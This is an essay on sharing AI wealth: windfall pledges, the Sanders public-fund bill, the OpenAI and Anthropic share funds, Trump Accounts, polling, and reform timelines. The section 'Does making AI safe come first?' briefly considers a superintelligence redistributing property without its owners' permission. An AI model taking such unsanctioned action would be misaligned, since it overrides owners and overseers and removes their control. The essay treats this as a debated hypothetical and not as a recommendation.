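In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Huang and Manning criticised the clause, writing that a company whose profits equalled 10 percent of world output would give away about 1.81 percent of them. But that figure is the gift as a share of world output. The company would give away 18 percent of its profits, so the clause is about ten times as generous as they suggest.

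Their main objection doesn't depend on that figure. The clause takes effect only after one company has become extraordinarily powerful, and such a company might overturn or ignore the promise. Even if it paid, its staff would decide how to divide the money among billions of people, and its owners would keep the other $8.2 trillion a year.

Huang and Manning also doubt that governments would let any company grow so large. The Bell telephone system's revenue peaked in the 1970s at about 0.4 percent of world output, and the American government broke it up. This doubt is hard to reconcile with their first objection, because a government strong enough to break up the company could presumably also make it keep a signed promise.

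OpenAI once made a similar promise. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and reserved anything beyond that for its nonprofit parent. It dropped the limit when it restructured in October 2025, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit lost its claim to nearly all of the most extreme profits but received about 26 percent of the company's shares, already worth over $100 billion. So a company may well renegotiate a pledge once the windfall looks likely, and the public's share then depends on whether officials can still bargain with the company.

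### Spreading ownership first

Huang and Manning prefer predistribution. They suggest encouraging AI companies to list on the stock market, sharing computing power between countries, and supporting tools that make workers more capable. In Noema, they also describe a bond that would let citizens invest in their country's AI industry for a fixed return plus an "AI dividend". In another example, a trucking company gives up shares in return for permission to run driverless lorries, and the drivers it replaces receive some of those shares.

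Their favourite precedent is the GI Bill of 1944, which gave American veterans education, home loans and business loans. Diamandis prefers the Homestead Act of 1862, under which the government gave out land in 160-acre parcels. About 1.6 million claims succeeded.

Both laws gave people things they could make valuable by working. A degree raised a veteran's wages, and a homesteader had to farm the land. Under full automation, training would no longer raise anyone's income, though shares or land could still provide income. Huang and Manning reply that people could put their own AI systems to work. But processors lose about 30 percent of their value each year, so a family that received $10,000 worth of them would have less than $300 worth after ten years. The government would therefore have to keep giving people computing power, and a later government could stop.

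### What politicians and companies offered in 2026

The largest proposal is Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, which would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, 2026). Companies that also did other business would have to split off their AI business so that the public could receive half of it. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, or about $20,500 for each of 342 million Americans. Paying out 5 percent a year would give each person $1,023. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it in June (Fortune, 2026), and it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to Roll Call.

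It isn't obvious where the cash would come from. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have struggled to make a profit, and a company without profits can't pay dividends for long. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell a twentieth of its shares every year, and its stake would shrink from half of the industry to about 30 percent in ten years. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses if share prices fell. The government would lose no money of its own, since it would have paid nothing for the shares, but people's payments would still fall.

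President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake, and told reporters in June that "it would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Under the version his administration discussed with OpenAI, companies would donate shares voluntarily, and industry sources expected donations of between 1 and 5 percent (Fortune, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured putting the shares into a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them in Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children.

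In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would include people "not invested in financial markets", as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. By July, OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5 percent of its shares. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* puts the stake's value at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation, which is $125 per American.

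Altman wants every leading American AI company to give the same share to a fund like Alaska's. If all the companies covered by the Sanders bill gave 5 percent, the fund would hold $700 billion and could pay everyone about $102 a year.

Anthropic announced its own fund in October 2026 in *Investing in the public benefit*. If stockholders approve, 5 percent of the company's shares will go to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If these rises compound, a tenfold increase in value would include five of them, and the fund could hold 15 percent. This resembles the Windfall Clause because the public's share grows with the company's success, but the board can decline to add anything.

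The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity. Anthropic says this will let it choose between different kinds of giving, possibly including direct payments to some groups of people, and that it won't use the shares for lobbying. Brady (2026) points out in *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?* that Anthropic's leaders can use the money as they see fit. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) that Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or benefit from it. Anthropic says the fund and pledges by its founders and staff would together put about 20 percent of its shares toward public benefit, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

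Anthropic has also said it is exploring a "digital dividend" for Americans, funded by taxes on the AI sector, according to The Financial Express.

Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, promotes a voluntary alternative in which companies and rich people put money into Trump Accounts. In July he predicted more than $100 billion of private commitments within a year (Bennett 2026, *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts as investor Brad Gerstner predicts $100B*). Michael and Susan Dell had already given $6.25 billion, or $250 each for 25 million children. In October Elon Musk promised every American child one share of his rocket and AI company SpaceX, then worth about $148. Diamandis estimates that this would take 1.5 percent of Musk's stake.

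The payments in the table assume that each fund or account pays out 5 percent of its value a year.

| Proposal | Value of the shares or gifts | Who would control them | Status | Value per person | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | $7 trillion | Federal commission | Bill before Congress | $20,500 | $1,023 |
| OpenAI's 5 percent | $42.6 billion | Undecided | Early talks | $125 | $6 |
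| Anthropic's 5 percent | $75–100 billion | Anthropic | Needs stockholders' approval | $219–292 | $11–15 |
| Gerstner's forecast | $100 billion | Children's families | Prediction of voluntary gifts | $1,390 per child | $69 per child |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | $10.7 billion | Children's families | Promised for 2027 | $148 per child | $7 per child |

Only the Sanders bill would pay an amount that most people would notice. Diamandis calculates that Musk's gift and Anthropic's first 5 percent together equal about two days of American wages and benefits. He still thinks ownership is better than a cheque because shares grow, but even $1,390 per child would have to grow more than 170-fold before a 5 percent annual payout reached $1,000 a month.

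Trump Accounts also leave out adults, who have jobs to lose. In *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, Cannon (2026) proposes similar accounts that would give adults a stake in technology companies.

### Who would be in control

Trammell and Ho rank philanthropy below even a basic income, because people who depend on gifts have no control over the capital. Anthropic's fund counts as philanthropy even though it consists of shares, since Anthropic would keep the shares and decide who benefits. The Sanders fund is a sovereign wealth fund whose commission could use half the votes to block a company's decisions. Gerstner's plan is closer to universal basic capital, but it would give families far too few shares to influence any company.

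Control of a company and income from it needn't go together. A country could give its citizens all the dividends from non-voting shares, or give a public commission a decisive vote but no share of the profits.

Trammell and Ho also give three reasons for a government to hand out capital rather than cash that people could use to buy shares themselves. People who have always lived on wages may save too little. Widely spread ownership may protect everyone from domination by a few owners, including people who would rather have had the cash. And a large fund can buy into private companies that small investors can't reach. Protection from domination is the strongest reason to act early, but it requires a large stake with voting rights, which no company has offered.

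### What Americans tell pollsters

In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about moving half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. It found that 69 percent were in favour, or 64 percent when the question mentioned Sanders (Tilo 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). Even with his name in the question, 48 percent of Republicans supported the proposal. Support was highest among people under 30, at 81 percent.

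A separate poll that month let people choose as many AI policies as they liked from a list. A tax on AI that paid a dividend was the most popular choice, but only 39.9 percent chose it, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*. The gap suggests that many people who agree to such a plan when asked about it wouldn't pick it from a list, but it doesn't prove that the first poll overstated support, because the two polls covered different policies. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* also cites question wording as a reason for caution.

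Support could fall once opponents started campaigning. Some analysts told The Center Square that the Sanders bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. Others object that it violates property rights and would discourage investment. For example, an investor who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the government will take half of a new company expects to lose a tenth of its value, and so will invest less. Donated shares avoid this problem, which is one reason companies prefer to give a little voluntarily.

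### Buying shares at the market price

A government that doesn't want to take shares or wait for gifts could buy them. But the price of a share already reflects what investors expect AI companies to earn. Suppose the government borrows $100 billion to buy AI shares, ignoring interest. Investors think there is a one-in-five chance that AI transforms the economy and the shares rise to $400 billion, and a four-in-five chance that they fall to $25 billion. At those odds the shares are worth $100 billion on average, which is what the government paid, so it can expect a profit only if investors underestimate AI. If the true chance that AI transforms the economy is two in five, for example, the shares are worth $175 billion on average.

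The American government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and Axios reports that the stake had gained nearly 400 percent by the following July. One successful purchase during a boom in chip shares is weak evidence that officials can choose good investments. Zuckerman adds that economists on the left and right have warned against an American fund because the government runs a deficit and would have to borrow the money. Norway, by contrast, saved income it already had.

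Defenders can accept all of this and still favour buying because it provides the insurance that Korinek and Lockwood describe. People buy insurance without expecting to profit from it. In the example, the government gains $300 billion if people need help and loses $75 billion if they still have jobs. Many Americans can't buy this insurance for themselves because they have no savings.

Taxes might achieve the same result more simply. If a company earns $100, the federal government takes $21 in corporate tax, and a public fund with 5 percent of the shares is entitled to $3.95 of the remaining $79. Raising the tax rate from 21 to 25 percent would bring in another $4. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance quoted by Axios, summed up this view as "JUST. TAX. THEM." But shares have the advantage of rising in value before a company makes any taxable profit, and as Trammell and Ho point out,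 a shareholder gets its dividends wherever the company moves.

### Would the government regulate its own companies?

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it restricts that company. In the summer of 2026, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, while OpenAI was discussing giving the government shares. Axios notes that the stake would give the government a vested interest in such decisions. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the idea a "political move" to win favour with the administration. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge worries that a government with shares would be less inclined to enforce safety rules.

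In Huang and Manning's example, a trucking company gives drivers shares in exchange for approval of its lorries. If the lorries turned out to be dangerous, the officials who made the deal could take them off the road only by reducing the value of the drivers' shares.

The temptation grows with the size of the stake. Suppose a new safety rule delays a model and lowers the value of every AI company by 10 percent. Under the Sanders bill, the public fund would lose $700 billion, or about $2,050 per person, and everyone's yearly payment would fall by about $102. If the public held only a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, the loss would be about $12 per person. A stake large enough to support people would therefore give voters a good reason to oppose safety rules, while a small one would hardly affect them, though it could still influence officials who wanted credit for its success.

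Sanders would answer that the commission's votes are meant to let the public slow AI down. That might work while commissioners cared more about safety than about dividends, but people who lived on the dividends would constantly pressure them. Governments already have a financial interest in AI through taxes and economic growth, and most still regulate industries that pay them a lot of tax.

A better safeguard might be to invest the fund across the whole economy, as Norway does by owning shares in thousands of companies around the world. A fund that owned only AI companies would gain from a reckless release that made them money, even if it harmed everybody else, while one that also owned banks, hospitals and farms would bear some of the harm. However, spreading the money this way would give people less insurance against AI companies taking most of the economy's income.

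### Keeping the shares

The public's stake in a company can shrink when the company issues new shares. Suppose the public owns 5 of a company's 100 shares, and the company sells 100 new ones to pay for data centres. The public now has 2.5 percent of the votes. If the new investors paid a fair price, the public hasn't lost money, because the company is worth twice as much. But the public loses money if the company sells new shares to insiders below a fair price. A company could also move its best technology into a new firm in which the public had no stake.

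Lawyers can deal with most of this. A contract can fix a fund's percentage, or the fund can have the right to buy new shares in proportion to its holding, though it needs cash to use that right. Neither would help if the winner were a company founded after the fund got its shares. Requiring every AI company to hand over shares when it reaches a certain size would cover newcomers too, and founders would know the cost before starting.

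A later Congress could also sell the fund or spend it, which would be harder if people owned the shares individually. Alaska's governor halved a dividend with a single veto, but a president who wanted the shares in 72 million children's accounts would have to take private property from nearly every family with children. Parents would notice the loss, and the courts might stop him.

People can give up their own protection, however. An American family that is behind on the rent might reasonably sell its AI shares, as many Russians sold their vouchers. If the family sold $1,390 worth and the shares then rose a hundredfold, it would have given up shares worth $139,000. Trammell and Ho mention limits on selling as one answer. They similarly suggest that people might be barred from borrowing against a basic income, just as Americans can't borrow against their Social Security pensions.

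The rules for Trump Accounts already require children to keep donated shares, but only for five years or until the end of the year in which they turn 17, whichever comes first. All the shares that Musk gives in 2027 will be free for sale by the end of 2032, which could be before people need them most. A longer holding period would worsen the problem Brady notes, that families who have to keep a single company's shares can't sell them if the company gets into trouble.

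A government could avoid both problems by letting people exchange their shares for a broad index fund at any time, but never for cash. They could spend the dividends, and nobody could lose the whole stake through one bad year or one failed company. Poor families would own investments they couldn't cash in during an emergency, so the government would still need an ordinary welfare system.

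## Reasons to settle distribution afterwards

People who would rather wait doubt that arranging ownership in advance is worth the drawbacks, such as leaving a poor family with AI shares it can't sell in an emergency. They argue that future wealth will make sharing cheap, that nobody knows what the new economy will look like, that superintelligent advisers could design better rules, and that early rules might make mistakes permanent.

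### How far would 1 percent go?

Rudolf Laine expects AI to take power away from ordinary people, but not necessarily to leave them poor. If American billionaires gave 1 percent of their wealth to the rest of the world today, each person would get about $8. Laine calculates that the billionaires' fortunes would have to double 16 times, growing about 65,500-fold, before the same 1 percent came to $500,000 for every person on Earth.

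If wealth doubled every year, the gift would reach $500,000 per person in 16 years. If wealth doubled every 25 years, growing a little under 3 percent a year, that would take 400 years. After ten years, the gift would be worth about $7,800 in the fast case and $10 in the slow one.

Fast growth also makes generosity less important. Billionaires who gave 10 percent instead of 1 percent would reach the target about 3.3 doublings sooner, which is just over three years in the fast case and 83 years in the slow one. So the abundance argument is strong if AI makes growth explosive, but very weak otherwise.

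Scott Alexander's essay about owning a moon, on Astral Codex Ten, jokingly makes the same argument. It urges well-off people in Silicon Valley who were scrambling to get rich before AI arrived to do something worth remembering instead. He gave the arithmetic in a follow-up, *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows 100-fold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could stay as well off as they are now if 1 percent of wealth were redistributed, because 1 percent of an economy 100 times larger equals today's entire economy. After millionfold growth, 0.0001 percent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government, so Alexander expects the future rich to redistribute enough.

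The 25 percent is weak evidence of what owners would give freely, because governments collect it by law, largely from people who work and vote. The 2 percent is given voluntarily, but much of it goes to churches and universities. Still, the target doesn't require every owner to be generous. If one owner in fifty, each with an average fortune, gave away half of it, the gifts would total 1 percent of all owners' wealth. Everyone else would then depend on a few donors, who could attach conditions or stop giving.

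The money might also come too late for some people. Alexander accepts that workers in the industries AI reaches first could run out of savings before the economy has grown much. Even if billionaires' wealth doubled every year, 1 percent of it would be worth only about $240 per person after five years.

Some goods would stay scarce no matter how rich everyone became. The AI 2027 scenario, in a passage Alexander quotes when discussing the essay *On Owning Galaxies*, describes a future in which everyone has enough but Manhattan penthouses move "even further out of the average person's reach". Suppose 100 people want the ten flats that overlook a park. If ten of them become 10,000 times richer and the rest become 100 times richer, everyone can buy far more food and travel, but the same ten people get the flats.

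*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* argues that length of life could become one of these scarce goods. The post responds to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario's epilogue, some people buy other people's galaxies. The post argues that if minds can run on computers, someone with 1,000 galaxies might live roughly 1,000 times as long as someone with one. This is very speculative, and the poorer person would still live for an extraordinarily long time. The post also draws a more familiar comparison with poor people in rich countries, who rarely die of famine but sometimes die because they can't get medicine or a home.

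Abundance does even less for political standing, since a gift gives its recipients no say in decisions. Alexander calls coups and oligarchy serious concerns, but says they are more about freedom and democracy than about poverty. His essay therefore addresses the fear of poverty but leaves open whether people would keep a lasting political say.

Alexander (2025) thinks voters might eventually equalise wealth. Voters tolerate large fortunes while the economy needs investors, but he suspects they would be less patient with immortal, unemployed plutocrats. Voters could tax capital until fortunes grew more slowly than the economy. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year and a fortune by 5 percent after tax, the fortune's share of the economy would halve about every 15 years, even if its owner spent nothing. Alexander considers this outcome "pretty likely", provided nobody is strong enough to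 overthrow the government.

### Rules for an economy nobody has seen

*Liberalism Forever*, by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib (2026), is the fullest recent defence of relying on voters. It compares today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw that industrial capitalism could push down wages and concentrate wealth, and predicted a crisis. Democracies responded with welfare states whose details nobody could have predicted. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have imagined that jobs like coal mining would give way to jobs like ultrasound technician, either. Goldstein and Salib think voters don't have to know the best policy in advance, as long as they notice when things are going badly and vote the government out.

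Sam Altman has made similar remarks. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he predicted that the world would grow rich enough to consider policies it could never consider before, and that a new social contract would come gradually. In March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he repeated an idea he had read online, that people spent centuries learning to manage scarcity and must now quickly learn to manage abundance.

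A law that gave the public half the shares of AI developers, roughly as the Sanders bill would, is a sensible rule that could still fail to share AI's benefits widely. Goldstein and Salib point out that AI could be owned in very different ways. The table uses invented numbers for an economy in which AI produces 100 a year. Whatever the developers don't keep goes to their customers, to the owners of chips and power stations, or to the AI systems themselves.

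| Who owns the AI | Developers' profit | Public's half |
|---|---|---|
| One private company | 80 | 40 |
| A few companies that compete fiercely | 20 | 10 |
| Many people, who run cheap models themselves | 5 | 2.5 |
| The AI systems, which sell their own labour | 0 | 0 |

If the government owned the only advanced AI, it wouldn't need the shares, so a law that looks radical today could collect almost nothing.

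The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an example of a rule that has aged badly. Forethought notes that it refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies in the solar system hold vastly more resources than the Moon. It is still unclear which private uses of those resources the treaty forbids.

But uncertainty is a better reason to adopt broad rules than to adopt none. A fund that owned part of every large company, including chip makers and power companies, would receive something in each of the first three cases in the table. A law could also promise citizens a fixed share of national income and let later governments decide what to tax. Either approach would require much less guesswork than choosing which AI companies will succeed.

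Waiting for better information is also only useful if voters can still act on it. Goldstein and Salib think they could, because a leader in a democracy needs the support of about half the voters, and most voters would have lost their jobs. If one private company owned all the AI, taking it over and sharing its profits would be politically easy, since hardly any voters would be worse off. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the unemployed would be a weak minority. But the argument fails if the police and the army run on AI that obeys the company, because parliament could then pass the law but not enforce it.

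Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a state living on AI taxes would neglect its citizens as some oil states do. Those states usually own the oil, whereas a state that taxed private AI would depend on the owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. But only owners would have that power, so it would protect ordinary people only if they owned some of the AI. Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to spread ownership, but the need for broad ownership is a reason to spread it while voters are certainly strong enough to insist on it.

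### Who would the advisers work for?

One argument for waiting is that tax reform won't help if superintelligence turns out to be dangerous, and that a safe superintelligence can write better tax law than people can. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought consider this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and accept it for some problems. For example, if AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, there is limited value in paying more people to search by hand now.

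People who favor settling distribution afterwards think waiting is a mistake if the problem will arrive before the AI that could solve it, if the chance to act will be gone by then, or if the work would take years even with AI's help. Many questions about distribution meet none of these conditions, so they can wait. For example, a superintelligent economist could work out how much a tax would discourage investment, and a government that had set the wrong rate could change it.

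Preventing a small group from seizing power can't wait until after superintelligence, because the group could take power with AI well short of that and would then control the superintelligence when it came. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take over the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power, those people will have more reason to resist limits on it.

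Advanced AI might help with the commitment problem. Goldstein and Salib expect it to make promises easier to monitor and more credible. Suppose an owner could irreversibly program his robots to give the public a tenth of everything they made. People could then rely on his promise even if they had no power over him. This would remove one of the main reasons for acting early, but he would still need a reason to make the promise.

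In the imaginary country where ten people own all the machines, suppose the owners and the other 990 people had equally brilliant negotiators. The negotiators could find any deal that benefits both sides, but the 990 would have almost nothing to offer, and better negotiators can't change that. They would help more before full automation, when both sides still have something to trade.

People may also ignore good advice. Researchers have known for decades about better voting methods than plurality rule, in which the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. Hardly any major institution has adopted them because, Forethought explains, changing how people make decisions also changes who has power. Better knowledge may not be enough to reform ownership either.

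Much therefore depends on whose instructions the advisers follow. MacAskill argues that an adviser could either serve its user's self-interest or push back as a person of good character would. The first kind would give expert help to a president who wanted to avoid the next election. Access also matters, because privacy and procurement rules could keep officials from using the best systems, leaving AI companies better advised than their regulators. Governments can decide who gets good advisers, and what those advisers must refuse to do, before anyone asks the advisers to redesign the tax system.

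### Rules that expire

Early reformers could also pass the wrong law. MacAskill worries that AI could enforce laws indefinitely, so he wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless lawmakers renew them. The idea goes back at least to Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years.

Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, shows that temporary rules can be easier to agree on. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent ones started after five years, and these took effect four years later. According to Forethought, making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

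MacAskill uses the term "viatopia" for a society that hasn't chosen a final destination but is well equipped to find a good one. It would be rich and peaceful, face little risk of catastrophe, keep many futures open and make collective decisions well. This suggests that people today should worry less about choosing the ideal distribution and more about making sure people can change it later.

Goldstein and Salib object to his formal definition, which requires a society's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. They imagine a well-meaning group that could seize power and would then have a 20 percent chance of achieving 50 percent of the best possible value. A democracy would certainly achieve 45 percent. The coup is worth only 10 percent on average, but only the coup could reach the threshold. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it has less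 force against the practical advice, because a coup would take away most people's ability to change course.

Anyone who wants to keep options open should therefore support some reforms now, because voters can correct a mistaken tax only if elections continue. MacAskill wants military AI to come from several suppliers, with more than one branch of government overseeing it, so that nobody can easily use it to end elections. Rules about who can vote are another such reform. Goldstein and Salib warn that if every AI system had a vote, whoever bought the most computing power could create enough like-minded voters to win. They defend existing institutions, but say that this is not an argument for complacency and that those institutions may need radical updating.

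An expiry date favours those who want a law to end, though. Suppose a parliament passes two laws in 2030, and both lapse in 2050 unless it renews them. One pays every citizen a yearly income, and the other lets a company mine an asteroid. If the owners of AI have become the strongest group by 2050, they can end the income just by blocking a vote, but they need to win a vote to keep the mine. Expiry therefore protects the public when it applies to privileges for the powerful, but when it applies to the public's own protections, people have to win them again with less leverage. It would be safer to review the income regularly but continue it unless parliament voted to end it.

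Governments could also divide resources in stages. *AI 2040* raises the idea of distributing 10 percent of space resources at first, another 10 percent after a century and another after a millennium. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* suggests allocating everything within 1,000 light-years first and deciding separately about each further 1,000 light-years. The second zone has seven times the volume of the first, so most of the space would still be unallocated after the first stage. One commenter objected that people could copy themselves to claim larger shares, and the post's author replied that copies could count as one person.

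Goldstein and Salib would rather assign clear property rights, even to whoever gets there first, because owners have a reason to use resources well and can sell them to someone who would use them better. They point out that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel don't dominate the world today, despite their enormous early advantages. But although trade can move a mine to a better operator, the person who got it for nothing keeps the money from the sale, so the initial allocation still affects who gets rich.

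### Does making AI safe come first?

Some people think an aligned superintelligence would make all these arrangements unnecessary. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* also considers superintelligences so well aligned that they would eliminate inequalities themselves. If alignment means this, people who want wealth shared fairly should work on alignment and let the AI decide how to distribute it.

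Alexander replied to *On Owning Galaxies* that this kind of alignment is possible but very hard, and that mainstream researchers aren't working on it. He expects AI to keep following its company's specification, which would preserve much of the existing order. Forethought gives a commercial reason to expect the same. Companies want models whose moral judgments are predictable and uncontroversial, which rules out redistributing the world's wealth without permission. Doing so would also alarm safety researchers, who might struggle to tell an AI that took property for everyone's benefit from one that took it for its own purposes.

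Alignment comes first in the sense that no law about ownership matters if AI obeys nobody. A legislator with time for only one bill could reasonably choose one on safety. But an AI that reliably obeys its owners leaves distribution to them, so solving alignment in that sense would make ownership rules more important. The two tasks also mostly need different people. Tax officials who build a payment system next year wouldn't otherwise be doing alignment research.

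Early rules about sharing could even make AI safer. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* argues that if people expect to keep forever whatever they hold when AGI arrives, they will take reckless bets and fight safety measures that might delay their gains. It says *AI 2040* shares the concern that people would compete for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk. There is little direct evidence of this so far beyond the anxious jokes about a permanent underclass that Alexander was answering. But an engineer whose only chance of lasting wealth is a stake in the winning company has a reason to oppose a year of safety tests, because a rival could catch up and leave the engineer with nothing. Someone guaranteed a share of whatever AI produces, whichever company wins, would lose much less from the delay.

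## How fast reform can move and whether AI should wait for it

A guaranteed share of AI's output might make people more willing to accept a delay, but a legislature would have to pass the guarantee first. Some forecasters now expect AI to outperform top experts within a year or two. Laws that share wealth have usually taken much longer, so for reform to come first, it would have to move unusually fast or AI would have to slow down.

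### How much time the forecasts leave

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group also sees a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks and be able to automate all white-collar work.

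Two founders of Google DeepMind have made forecasts using other definitions. Shane Legg's "minimal AGI" is an AI that can do the kinds of thinking we typically expect of a person. In November 2026 he put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Demis Hassabis uses a stricter definition, human-level cognition across the whole range of abilities, and expects AI to meet it within two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

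None of these dates is a forecast of full automation. AI could outperform every lawyer and accountant while people still fitted pipes and nursed patients, so people might keep earning wages for some years afterward. Rules about who controls police and military AI would still be urgent, because a coup wouldn't require full automation.

The dates could easily be wrong. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of Lifland's group gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group changed its mind mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The chance of such a large AI speed-up was less than 4 percent in the group's forecasting model, and the group isn't sure why the model was wrong.

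A forecast that moves this much in three months could move back, but recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Professional-quality forecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

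### How long large reforms have taken

| Reform | What preceded it | Early proposal | Law | First payments or care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British old-age pensions | Decades of campaigning | 1878 | 1908 | 1909 |
| American Social Security pensions | The Great Depression | 1934 | 1935 | 1940 (monthly pensions) |
| British National Health Service | The Second World War | 1942 | 1946 | 1948 |
| Medicare, American health cover for the old | A landslide election | 1957 | 1965 | 1966 |
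| American pandemic payments | Covid-19 | March 2020 | March 2020 | April 2020 |

Most of the delay in introducing British pensions and Medicare was political. Britain argued about pensions for thirty years and then began paying them five months after the law passed. In the other three cases, a depression, a war and a pandemic shortened the debate. But Medicare passed without a disaster, after an election gave its supporters a large majority.

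If AI transforms the economy in two years, a government that passed the law soon could probably set up a simple payment in time, but probably not if it first needed another thirty years to persuade people.

### Does it take a catastrophe?

Rudolf Laine's doubts about radical redistribution draw on *The Great Leveler* (2017), in which the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only mass war, revolution, state collapse and plague have ever greatly reduced inequality. In Japan, one of his cases, the richest 1 percent's share of income fell from 19.9 percent in 1938 to 6.4 percent in 1945, after wartime controls, inflation and bombing had destroyed their profits. The Black Death killed at least a third of the people in many parts of Europe, and the shortage of workers let survivors demand higher wages.

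Critics point out that disasters have had different effects in different places. Landlords in much of eastern Europe eventually responded to the shortage of workers by forcing peasants into serfdom. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that the plague of 1630 in northern Italy did little to reduce inequality, partly because rich families had changed how they passed on property so that deaths no longer broke up their estates.

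Inequality has also fallen in peacetime. Brazil's Gini coefficient fell from about 0.59 to 0.53 between 2001 and 2012, helped by cash transfers and higher minimum wages. Scheidel considers such cases too small and fragile to refute him. Daniel Waldenström objects more broadly in *Richer and More Equal* (2024), arguing that wealth became less concentrated in the twentieth century mostly because ordinary people bought homes and saved for pensions, and less because the wars destroyed fortunes.

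Scheidel's history makes large redistribution look unlikely before superintelligence, and also after it, when people would no longer benefit from a shortage of workers or a need for soldiers. Waldenström's explanation gives more reason to hope for peaceful reform, but people paid for the homes and pensions he describes out of wages, so that process would also have to happen before full automation.

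But Scheidel's cases mostly involve taking existing fortunes. Owners resist that more than they resist claims on profits they have not yet made, so his history may make early reform look harder than it is.

### Conscripting wealth

In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied 20 countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich heavily mainly when conscripting huge armies. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, while countries that stayed out of the First World War raised theirs much less. Giving everyone the vote did not reliably lead to higher taxes on the rich, and neither did high inequality.

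Scheve and Stasavage explain the difference in terms of fairness. The state was forcing poor men to risk their lives while factory owners made money from the war, so people thought the owners should make a sacrifice too.

This motive is hard to separate from others. Governments that conscripted millions of men also needed a lot of money. The First World War also set off the Russian Revolution, and Magnus Rasmussen and Carl Henrik Knutsen argue in *Reforming to Survive* (2022) that fear of a similar one drove many governments to expand social policy. Headline tax rates can mislead too, since the 77 percent rate applied only to income above $1 million. Sweden, which fought in neither world war, later had some of the highest tax rates in the world.

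Even so, the finding suggests that extreme inequality alone won't lead voters to tax the owners of machines. Scheve and Stasavage doubt that wars will bring back high taxes on the rich, because modern armies need far fewer soldiers, and robot armies would need fewer still. A different fairness argument could conceivably replace the wartime one. People might say that AI companies owe them something for training models on everyone's writing and exposing everyone to the risks of AI.

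### Money within weeks

The American pandemic payments show how quickly a rich government can act. President Trump signed the law on March 27, 2020, and the first deposits of $1,200 per adult reached bank accounts about two weeks later. By early June the government had sent about 159 million payments, worth $267 billion. In September it was still writing to about nine million people who might have been eligible but hadn't claimed a payment.

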